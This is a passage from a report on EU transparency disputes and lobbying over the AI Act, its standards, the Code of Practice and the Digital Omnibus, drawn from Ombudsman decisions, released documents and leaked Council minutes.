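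The Commission's reply to this finding was mixed. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026), a network of campaign groups that opposed the package, called it a "partial climbdown". The Commission is also revising its rules on preparing laws. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, object that the revision lets a single Commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation. They add that it sets no transparency or balance requirements for the smaller, targeted consultations the Commission can hold instead.

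### X's risk report

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must send the Commission a yearly report assessing risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. A journalist asked the Commission for the first report from the social media company X, covering 2023. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests and its own investigation, opened in December 2023, into whether X was complying with the Act. It did not examine the report passage by passage because it considered the whole document covered by a general presumption of confidentiality.

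After her staff read the report, Anjinho found maladministration and asked the Commission to assess the report for the widest possible release, in the European Ombudsman's November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. She based her reasoning on the document's purpose. EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for procedures in which the authorities must respect professional secrecy, but she did not regard the risk reports as similarly sensitive. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish them, with redactions where needed, on a timetable that does not depend on the progress of the Commission's own assessment. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, adds Anjinho's conclusion that a platform may hold back only information that can reasonably count as sensitive.

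The Commission did not follow the recommendation, and Anjinho confirmed her finding on 7 May 2026. By then X had published a redacted version, so only the passages X had blacked out were still in dispute. Nobody outside the Commission and the Ombudsman's office could compare the two versions, so X's view of what was sensitive determined what the public could read.

The Commission had reason to worry about its investigation, since a company under investigation, or a competitor, might learn something from material that the investigators rely on. But Anjinho had asked it only to look at each part and say what harm its release would do, and it could still have withheld some passages afterwards. The Commission was defending its right not to make that assessment. It takes the same approach elsewhere. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes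 internal guidance telling officials to refuse certain investigation files unread, even where the courts have "not (yet)" accepted a presumption.

### Who writes the AI standards

The Commission has asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Anjinho pointed out in her opening letter that the work involves broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

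Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a study of the committee in January 2025. No public list gives the members' employers, so the group made its own count. It found that 54 of the 143 members worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Civil society accounted for 9 per cent. Euronews (2025) reported that Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Those four American firms had about as many members as all the civil society organisations combined.

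While preparing the study, the group had sent questions to the European Commission. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produced, although it could review the finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. It also said that the committee's minutes could not be made public because of data protection and copyright. In May 2025 the group made an access-to-documents request for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. It complained to the Ombudsman in July, before the Commission had answered. At the end of August, three and a half months after the request, the Commission replied that the responsible department did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

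The group never made a confirmatory application, in which it could have demanded a ruling on whether the European Commission "holds" minutes that its staff can open on another organisation's system. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission disclosed that five officials from its AI Office had logins to the committee's folders on the standards bodies' online platform. It said that the officials could not have found the experts' employers there, because the platform showed only which national standards body had appointed each expert.

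In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice had held, and that the Commission must therefore make sure the people writing them work openly. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise officials on policy.

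The Commission disputed the claim of industry dominance, citing a questionnaire that a task group of the committee had launched in March 2025. In its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. The results also depend on who responded. Outsiders cannot resolve this because the results are on the closed platform. The Commission added that the work needs technical expertise from industry, whose firms will be the main users of the standards. It also noted that EU-funded organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions followed the committee's work. The small-business organisation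 chaired the working group responsible for the risk-management standard.

The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal carries a reference to it, so the 2024 judgment on toy-safety standards did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It rejected the expert-group model because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a strong objection to copying the expert-group rules wholesale, but a weaker one to publishing members' affiliations, since a committee can admit a company's engineer and say who employs her. On publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

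Anjinho had already observed in April 2026 that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards, and had not decided whether an overriding public interest could also require the release of minutes and lists of participants. The Commission was treating the lack of a ruling as support for its position.

The Commission had more evidence of its supervision. Seven of its officials attended the committee's work as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard against a checklist and found problems, for instance in how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission had also told the committee that an existing international standard on AI management systems would not meet the Act's rules on quality management, because it used "risk" in a different sense.

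On the basis of this evidence, Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more civil society organisations. She still made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

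Two days later, her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The Ombudsman had found the Commission's conduct adequate but still wanted a more open process. She judged only the Commission because private standards bodies are outside her remit. Readers could mistake the decision for a win by the complainant if they saw only the headline, or conclude that the process was open enough if they saw only the formal outcome. Her suggestion puts less pressure on the Commission than a recommendation would, because it isn't backed by a finding of wrongdoing.

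*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-technology think tank OpenForum Europe, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation. The Parliament and the Council could use it to require the publication of affiliations or minutes, which could do more than a suggestion. In the meantime, applicants can request specific papers that the Commission holds. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and its officials wrote comments on the drafts during the 2025 review. The Commission would probably cite commercial interests to withhold the comments, but it could not say that they belong to somebody else.

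### How often the institutions comply

Most institutions seem to cooperate, judging by the official figures. The institution concerned settled the matter in 61.1 per cent of the inquiries that the Ombudsman closed in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman*. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in 15.5 per cent and maladministration in 8.0 per cent. In most of the rest, she saw no reason to inquire further.

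Those inquiry outcomes do not measure how often institutions accept the Ombudsman's proposals. Her office has calculated that rate separately, and in the late 2010s it was around four in five. But the rate combines proposed solutions, suggestions and recommendations, and it is much easier for an institution to accept a suggestion about its website than to release a document it has fought to withhold. A settlement can also be a modest victory. The Europol case counts as a settlement, although the applicant obtained the wider access only after months of delay.

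In the technology cases, the Commission gave way where it was late and had no principle to defend. It held out over Thorn and X, where giving in would have weakened an argument it uses in other refusals, either that contacts with a company are commercially sensitive or that a whole class of documents is confidential. The Council behaved similarly in 2018, when the recommendation would have changed how all its working parties kept their records. The 80 per cent acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success in a dispute over a contested legislative file, and there are too few cases here to give a better estimate.

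Applicants can still quote recommendations that institutions have rejected. In *X's DSA risk assessment*, a request on the public website AsktheEU, the applicant cited four earlier Ombudsman decisions to argue that the Commission must test whether company information is really sensitive before withholding it. The Commission can disregard such decisions, but an applicant who sues in time can put the same argument to the General Court.

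## What have released documents shown about how the EU's AI rules were made?

Applicants have nevertheless obtained enough records to follow parts of how the AI Act was made, from the Council's early drafts to the measures that followed the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards, has published most of these records. It campaigns against corporate power in Brussels, so readers need to distinguish the documents it publishes from the conclusions it draws. Journalists at TIME and The Irish Times have obtained other records through their own requests.

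### General-purpose AI in the Council

The first large batch of released documents concerned general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that people can use for many different tasks. The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention these systems because it attached duties to particular uses. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, drew on requests to the Commission and to Sweden's diplomatic mission to the EU. The requests produced minutes of Council meetings, officials' notes of their meetings with Google, Microsoft and Facebook, some emails, and a paper that Google had sent the Commission. Schyns also interviewed about a dozen people following the negotiations.

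According to the Council minutes, the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed that providers of these systems check their own products against a lighter set of rules. The minutes of 17 May 2022 show that some governments welcomed the French text, while others wanted the law to leave out general-purpose AI. By then the Commission supported including it.

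In its paper of 11 July 2022, Google wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that their providers would find some of the Act's requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It also told the Commission that the French text shifted the whole burden to providers. Microsoft gave the reasoning in an open letter to the next presidency, held by the Czech Republic, arguing that a provider cannot comply with rules about a use without knowing what the use will be. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on the firm that adapts a system to a sensitive task. The US government sent the Czech presidency a paper with similar objections that September. Schyns replies that the adapting firm is often a small one, which would bear the compliance costs for a model somebody else built.

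In December 2022 the Council left it to the Commission to adapt the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI later, in an implementing act that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. Schyns calls the postponement "a win for Big Tech". She concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked, but writes that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect".

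The documents support a narrower account, showing what Google wanted and that the Commission knew it. Some governments already opposed the French text in May, two months before Google's paper, so the paper cannot explain their opposition. Earlier contacts might explain it, since a Google vice-president had made the same case at a conference in Brussels in April, and Facebook had told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act. The companies were also defending the Commission's own original position. The postponement did not last, because the 2024 Act places duties directly on the providers of general-purpose AI models.

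Schyns also argues that large technology companies lobbied through groups that claim to speak for small firms, though her evidence comes more from public letters and interviews than from requested documents. The sponsors of one such group, Allied for Startups, include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The group replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the proposed duties would also cover many European start-ups. The French and Czech missions did not reply to her.

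### The paper OpenAI sent to Brussels

In June 2023 TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), based on documents about OpenAI that it had requested from the Commission. TIME obtained the Commission's notes of two meetings and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. It printed the white paper in full, so readers can check Perrigo's account of it.

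OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI feared that the amendment would "inadvertently" cover its models, and recommended relying on the Act's labelling duties instead.

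Perrigo reported that the "final text" had left the amendment out. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights. Perrigo was referring to the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, a year before the law itself, but the 2024 Act also leaves the amendment out. It relies on labelling and does not treat a system as high-risk because its output looks human. It also does not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default.

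She was right about those two requests, but the Act also imposed duties on OpenAI that were not in the draft it had commented on. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported a separate category for such models.

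The timing weakens the case that OpenAI's white paper led to the amendment being dropped. *Byte by byte* (Corporate Europe Observatory, November 2023) reports that the Parliament's two lead negotiators were still proposing in March 2023 that systems like ChatGPT be classed as high-risk, six months after OpenAI had written to the Commission and the Council. Their position changed between March and June. OpenAI registered four meetings with members of the Parliament in March, but researchers have little evidence of what it said in them, because the right of access does not cover members' own notes.

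OpenAI told TIME that it had given officials an overview "at the request of policymakers" and had commented on the draft from experience. The Commission's notes are consistent with this. They record that OpenAI came to the first meeting, in June 2022, worried that officials would classify more systems as high-risk by default, and wanting to "know how they could help". A Commission official who spoke anonymously told Perrigo that the company had not said at that meeting what good regulation would look like. OpenAI set out its view in the white paper three months later. An invited comment can still be lobbying, but nothing in the released papers suggests that OpenAI hid from officials what it wanted.

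### What companies asked for during the trilogues

*Byte by byte* covers the following year, when the trilogues were under way. The Commission released notes of a Microsoft meeting to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the Swedish government released position papers that companies had sent to member states. The group published the papers in full.

The most elaborate paper was Meta's, a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' four-column document, but with the fourth column headed "Meta's suggestion". In it, Meta gave reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. Companies can therefore offer officials text ready to paste into a working document. The study points out that rights groups have far fewer staff to do the same.

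Comparing particular demands in the papers with the law that followed gives a mixed result. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models, the negotiators' term at the time for the most versatile models. The final Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them but does not require them to involve outsiders. Microsoft also preferred a duty on energy efficiency to one on environmental impact, and the Act requires providers to document energy consumption.

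The companies lost on copyright and chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome", but the final Act still requires providers to publish a summary of training content. Google and Microsoft wanted the transparency rules to cover only images, audio and video, or only deepfakes. The Act instead requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text as well as pictures.

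The study by Corporate Europe Observatory also concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogue, which goes beyond what the released documents show. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October 2023 argued that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier of rules for "very capable" models. Inside knowledge is possible, and the paper's title, "updated position", suggests that Microsoft was reacting to something. But Google had asked for a focus on "the most capable foundation models" in early September, so the idea was circulating among companies more than a month before the press report. Microsoft could have taken it from a leak, a conversation with a negotiator or its own industry. The study quotes no reply from Microsoft.

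### Following one clause from lobby paper to law

Most stages in the development of the Article 6(3) exemption for systems on the high-risk list can now be traced. The official texts contain the institutions' versions, and TIME and Corporate Europe Observatory used access-to-documents requests to obtain two of the company papers that officials received between those versions.

| Date | Document | Treatment of a system on the high-risk list |
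|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | It is always high-risk |
| September 2022 | OpenAI's white paper to the Commission and Council | Drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to select from, should not count as high-risk |
| December 2022 | Council position | It is exempt if its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to cause a significant risk |
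| June 2023 | Parliament position | It is high-risk only if it poses a significant risk, and a provider claiming otherwise notifies the authorities |
| 2023, during the trilogues | Microsoft's paper to member states | The provider should assess the system itself and show the assessment to authorities only on request |
| October 2023 | Provisional trilogue compromise | The provider assesses the system against fixed conditions |
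| 2024 | Final Act | It is exempt if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, but never if it profiles people; the provider records its assessment, shows it on request and registers the system in an EU database |

OpenAI's examples fit the final clause well. One of the four conditions exempts a system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and drafting exam questions is roughly that kind of work. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that the exemption in the Parliament's version "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Act matches OpenAI's examples in substance but does not use its words.

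OpenAI was not the only company to object. *Byte by byte* reports that Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" to classify every AI system used in employment as high-risk without a case-by-case assessment. Snap and Spotify also objected to high-risk categories. The final clause addresses Uber's complaint at least as directly as OpenAI's. To find out whether the white paper gave the Council the idea, a researcher would need the presidency's compromise texts from before September 2022. If one of those drafts already contained the exemption, the white paper cannot be its source.

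The link to Microsoft is closer. The Parliament wanted providers to notify the authorities when they claimed the exemption. Microsoft argued that understaffed authorities could not handle the notifications, and that companies should keep their assessments and produce them when asked. The final Act drops the notification requirement and requires providers to produce their assessments on request, as Microsoft had proposed. It also requires them to enter exempted systems in the database, which Microsoft had not proposed.

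The negotiators had also heard objections to the exemption. More than a hundred civil society organisations warned that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. The Parliament's lawyers objected that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously". According to the study, the conditions came from a Commission compromise proposal, and the negotiators made only small changes before agreeing to them in principle. The file shows that Microsoft presented this solution to governments while they were negotiating the clause, but none of the documents published so far shows who put it into the text or why the other negotiators accepted it.

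### How the meetings were counted

The two Corporate Europe Observatory reports are widely known for their counts of lobbying meetings, which come from lists that politicians and senior officials publish themselves, so no access request was needed. For the Parliament, the group used data that the volunteer project Parltrack had copied from members' online declarations. The group counted a meeting as about AI if its title or related-file field mentioned AI in some form, then sorted the lobbyists by type using public information.

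The January 2023 copy listed 35,287 meetings, of which 1,012 concerned AI. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the AI meetings, and civil society for 13 per cent. Google had the most, with 28, but the European consumer organisation BEUC was second with 18. By October 2023 the copy listed 277 AI meetings for that year. Industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of them, and civil society for one in ten.

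Schyns describes the weaknesses in the data. At the time, only the members leading work on a file had to declare meetings. Their assistants did not, although one assistant told her that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because they do the drafting. Some members declared meetings only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them, and nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group had declared any on AI. A member who declares everything therefore looks more heavily lobbied than one who declares nothing. The rise from 56 per cent to two-thirds could partly reflect changes in who was declaring.

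The Commission figures are more lopsided. By the group's count, senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. These figures leave out meetings held by the more junior officials who write most drafts, but a few missing entries would not reverse a ratio of seven to one. The counts are good evidence that companies had more access, though they do not show who asked for the meetings or what anybody said in them.

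### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose AI to a voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how providers can meet their duties. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it, and nearly 400 organisations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, appeared in April 2025 while the experts were writing the final version.

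The two groups relied on interviews and on lobbying papers they had "seen". They say little about how they got the papers, so a reader cannot tell which were released and which were leaked. In one paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat" to innovation. Google and Microsoft had sent papers to member states. Some industry positions on the Code are public. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in Germany's public register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

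Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of systemic risks that providers had to assess to a list of optional ones. They used identical wording, which is strong evidence that they coordinated or copied from a common text. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list, and the groups conclude that the companies "got their way". Several current and former members of the Parliament who had worked on the Act, including its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, of their "grave concern" about the change, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They protested that the assessment of various systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary", according to De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025).

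The Code published in July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The companies kept discrimination off this mandatory list. But the drafters gave up the idea of a purely optional list, so signatories must also draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, and the categories they have to consider include risks to fundamental rights.

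The copyright chapter also changed both in the companies' favour and against them. Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced a duty to check third-party datasets for copyright problems with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them, and the published Code dropped that measure. The third draft also weakened a ban on using a model to infringe copyright, but under the published Code signatories must again prohibit such uses in their terms. A comparison that ended with the third draft would therefore overstate the companies' success.

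A day after the code of practice on AI models was published, Meta and Google had not said whether they would sign it, and OpenAI was still reading the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then signed. Meta, which had attacked the second draft in a paper, refused.

There was also a dispute over access to the drafters. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, held dedicated workshops for model providers, and about half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had engaged "through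 the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. The claim about favouring is more defensible, since providers would have to carry out the Code and the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

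The groups also examined the consultancies the Commission had hired to organise the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had the largest technology firms as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, and the other two members of the consortium did not respond. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) alleged that the Commission was again giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage of drafting.

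### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two months later Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the proposed changes with the demands of companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counted seven of the eight changes as closely matching industry positions.

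Access requests contributed little to this study. Most of the quotations come from responses to the Commission's own public consultation, and one of the Google papers comes from the German lobby register. The groups published a few other letters, such as one from the association Dot Europe to the Danish government. Anyone can check quotations from public sources, but these sources don't show how officials reacted, so the study compares what the Commission received with what it produced and infers what happened in between.

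The Commission's proposals match lobbyists' requests more closely in some clauses than in others. The Commission proposed to let organisations refuse a person's request for their own data if the person "abuses" the right for other purposes. Google had asked for a right to refuse where answering would take "a disproportionate effort". Both would make refusals easier, but Google's test is the effort required of the organisation, while the Commission's is the person's motives. The German government had also lobbied for the change. The match is closer on the definition of personal data, where the Commission's text resembles the wording of the association DigitalEurope. But the Court of Justice had already ruled in September 2025 that whether coded data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. The groups themselves attribute an eighth change, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

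The Commission also proposed deleting the duty to register systems exempted under Article 6(3). Dot Europe had asked for this specifically, and DigitalEurope had asked for an end to all registration of AI systems. Without this duty, the exemption would work as Microsoft had suggested in 2023, with providers keeping their assessments on file until an authority asked for them.

The industry's main demand for the AI Act was a delay to the high-risk duties. DigitalEurope wanted them to start at least twelve months after the relevant harmonised standards were ready, and the association CCIA asked for something similar. Meta wanted to stop the Act's implementation and enforcement while legislators reformed it. The duties were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated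 products, according to EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*.

The amendment to the AI Act, which contains those dates, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Industry asked for the duties to be delayed, the Commission proposed a delay in its draft, and the final law included one. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were unfinished, which was true. A company could want the delay to save money, and an official could want it because nobody yet knew what compliance meant. The public papers can't show which motive was behind the delay, but the Commission's internal correspondence from 2025 might.

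### Two fights over files

The Commission's correspondence with technology companies is hard to get, even when it contains little. The Irish Times asked for letters that executives at Meta, Google and Amazon sent to Virkkunen after she took charge of digital policy in December 2024. Roberto Viola, the senior official in her department, refused on 6 May 2025. He argued that the letters contained the companies' views and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests".

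The Commission released the documents on appeal, a year after the original request. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* describes the contents. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, wrote of a "growing disconnect" between Europe's hopes for AI and its slow regulators. Google's Kent Walker mentioned an investment of more than €4.5 billion in a data centre in Virkkunen's native Finland, and said he wanted to discuss how the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were working. Amazon hoped to "contribute to enhancing the EU's competitiveness". None of this is a trade secret, and Meta was saying much the same in public.

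The newspaper sees the episode as a sign of how tightly the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, controls information. The letters contain nothing about that, but Viola's refusal does show that he treated a company's opinion on legislation as commercially sensitive, as the Commission had done with Thorn. A Commission spokesman told the paper that the Commission upheld the highest standards of transparency and released documents in nearly 80 per cent of cases. By the time the letters came out, the Code was finished and the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, so nobody could use them in those debates.

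The other fight is about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation, partly by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive, along with a regulation on patents essential to technical standards. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), the Commission said it was withdrawing both because it saw little prospect of agreement.

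Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, suspected another reason, noting that the withdrawal came after von der Leyen met the US vice-president, JD Vance, at the AI summit in Paris that month. He asked the Commission several times for the documents behind the decision but got no answer, Euronews reported. In July 2025 he announced that he was suing over the lack of transparency, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025) and Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*.

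The Commission must have sent Wölken a refusal at some point, because his lawsuit disputes the reasons it gave. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* lists the case as filed at the General Court on 26 September 2025 and describes only the part about the patent regulation. Wölken argues that the Commission relied on the exception for pending decisions although it had already withdrawn the proposal, and that it failed to find and keep all the relevant documents. The first argument may depend on dates, because the Commission announced the withdrawal in February but confirmed it only at the end of July, and could argue that the decision was still pending in between.

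The case, T-662/25, was still pending in November 2025, when Digital Policy Alert last recorded a step. In that step, the Parliament voted to maintain a lawsuit over the patent regulation, which appears to be a separate case challenging the withdrawal itself.

The sequence of events that Wölken points to is weak evidence, since the Commission would normally prepare its annual work programme well before publishing it. Dated drafts of the programme could settle much of the question. If the directive was already marked for withdrawal in January, the meeting in Paris did not cause the withdrawal. If it disappeared from the list of live proposals only in the last days before publication, the Commission would have more to explain. The political argument has continued without the documents. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that in October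 2026 the Commission was still defending the withdrawal, after members of the Parliament had called for the directive's revival. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that even the centrist parties that support von der Leyen disagreed about bringing the rules back.

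## What do leaked records show that requests do not?

The records that applicants have obtained about the AI Act mostly contain what companies told officials, and much less of what governments told one another in the Council. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) filled part of that gap in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, written for Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists. They analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, and interviewed people involved in the negotiations. They do not say who supplied the documents, as is usual with a leak.

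### What governments wanted for their police

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only military systems. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. Article 2(3) of the final Act exempts any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it.

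The other arguments were about bans on particular uses of AI. Most of the quoted remarks date from the weeks before the political deal of December 2023.

| Use of AI | What governments said in the leaked documents | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | Denmark wanted any ban to be "proportionate"; the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line | The ban covers workplaces and education, but not police or border authorities |
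| Sorting people by religion, politics or similar traits from biometric data | France wanted to keep the ability to search for people showing a belief or opinion, in cases of violent extremism or terrorism | The ban has an exception for labelling or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes; Greece wanted to exclude prisons and border zones from any ban | Police may search for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, with prior authorisation; a recital states that prisons and border control are not public places |
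| Predicting who will commit a crime | Spain called it "an important tool"; Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban | The ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |

The campaign that Maggiore and colleagues describe weakened the law compared with the Parliament's position. But the Act is still stricter on emotion recognition, biometric sorting and crime prediction than the Commission's original proposal, which banned none of them. The Parliament added bans on all three in 2023, and the governments then cut them back.

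*The Member States' Wish List*, Henning's article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, published in full a text that the Council presented during the final trilogue. Compared with that text, the final Act gave governments less on live facial recognition and more on national security. The Council's text listed 19 kinds of crime for which live facial recognition would be allowed, down from 32 in the Commission's original proposal. The Act dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the Council's list. The Council's text also exempted systems used exclusively for "military or defence purposes" and otherwise only left governments' own powers over national security untouched. The Act adds national security to the list of exempt purposes, but the quoted minutes do not show who secured the addition.

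The French government did not answer Investigate Europe's questions, but a week later the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, defended the policy in parliament. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the exchange, *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*, he said France had asked for exemptions because national security is a matter for the member states and because some of the rules would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools. Maggiore and colleagues warn that the exemptions could let police use AI surveillance on climate protests, but the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told them that national constitutions still protect people where the Act does not.

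Governments were the driving force behind these clauses, whereas studies based on released lobby papers mostly follow companies. The minutes that Maggiore and colleagues quote mention companies once, when the French delegation warned in November 2023 that firms might move to regions with weaker rights. The governments' aim was also older than the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces nearly the same exemption to 2021, when governments sought it in a draft law on privacy in electronic communications. In EUobserver, Fanta and Lavrilleux used other Council documents to report that France, Italy and Greece were among seven governments pressing for the EU's media freedom law to include broader wording that would permit spying on journalists. A supplier of surveillance tools may still have spoken to a ministry before the ministry instructed its ambassador, but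 Coreper minutes would not record that conversation.

Requests have covered a different part of the same subject. According to eucrim's *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties*, released documents show how eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases, and the European Clearing Board, a group of police innovation officials, worked to weaken safeguards. An applicant can obtain papers like these from a body that keeps its own files, but the Ombudsman found that officials in the Council often don't record which government said what. The Coreper minutes name governments, so they may be notes that a national delegation wrote for its own capital.

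### Documents that never left the company

An access request cannot obtain a document that a company kept to itself. In October 2020, two months before the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, Google staff drew up a 60-day plan for resisting it. Silicon UK reported that the plan aimed to remove "unreasonable constraints" on Google's business and to "increase pushback" on Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the plan included telling the US government and embassies that the rules threatened transatlantic relations.

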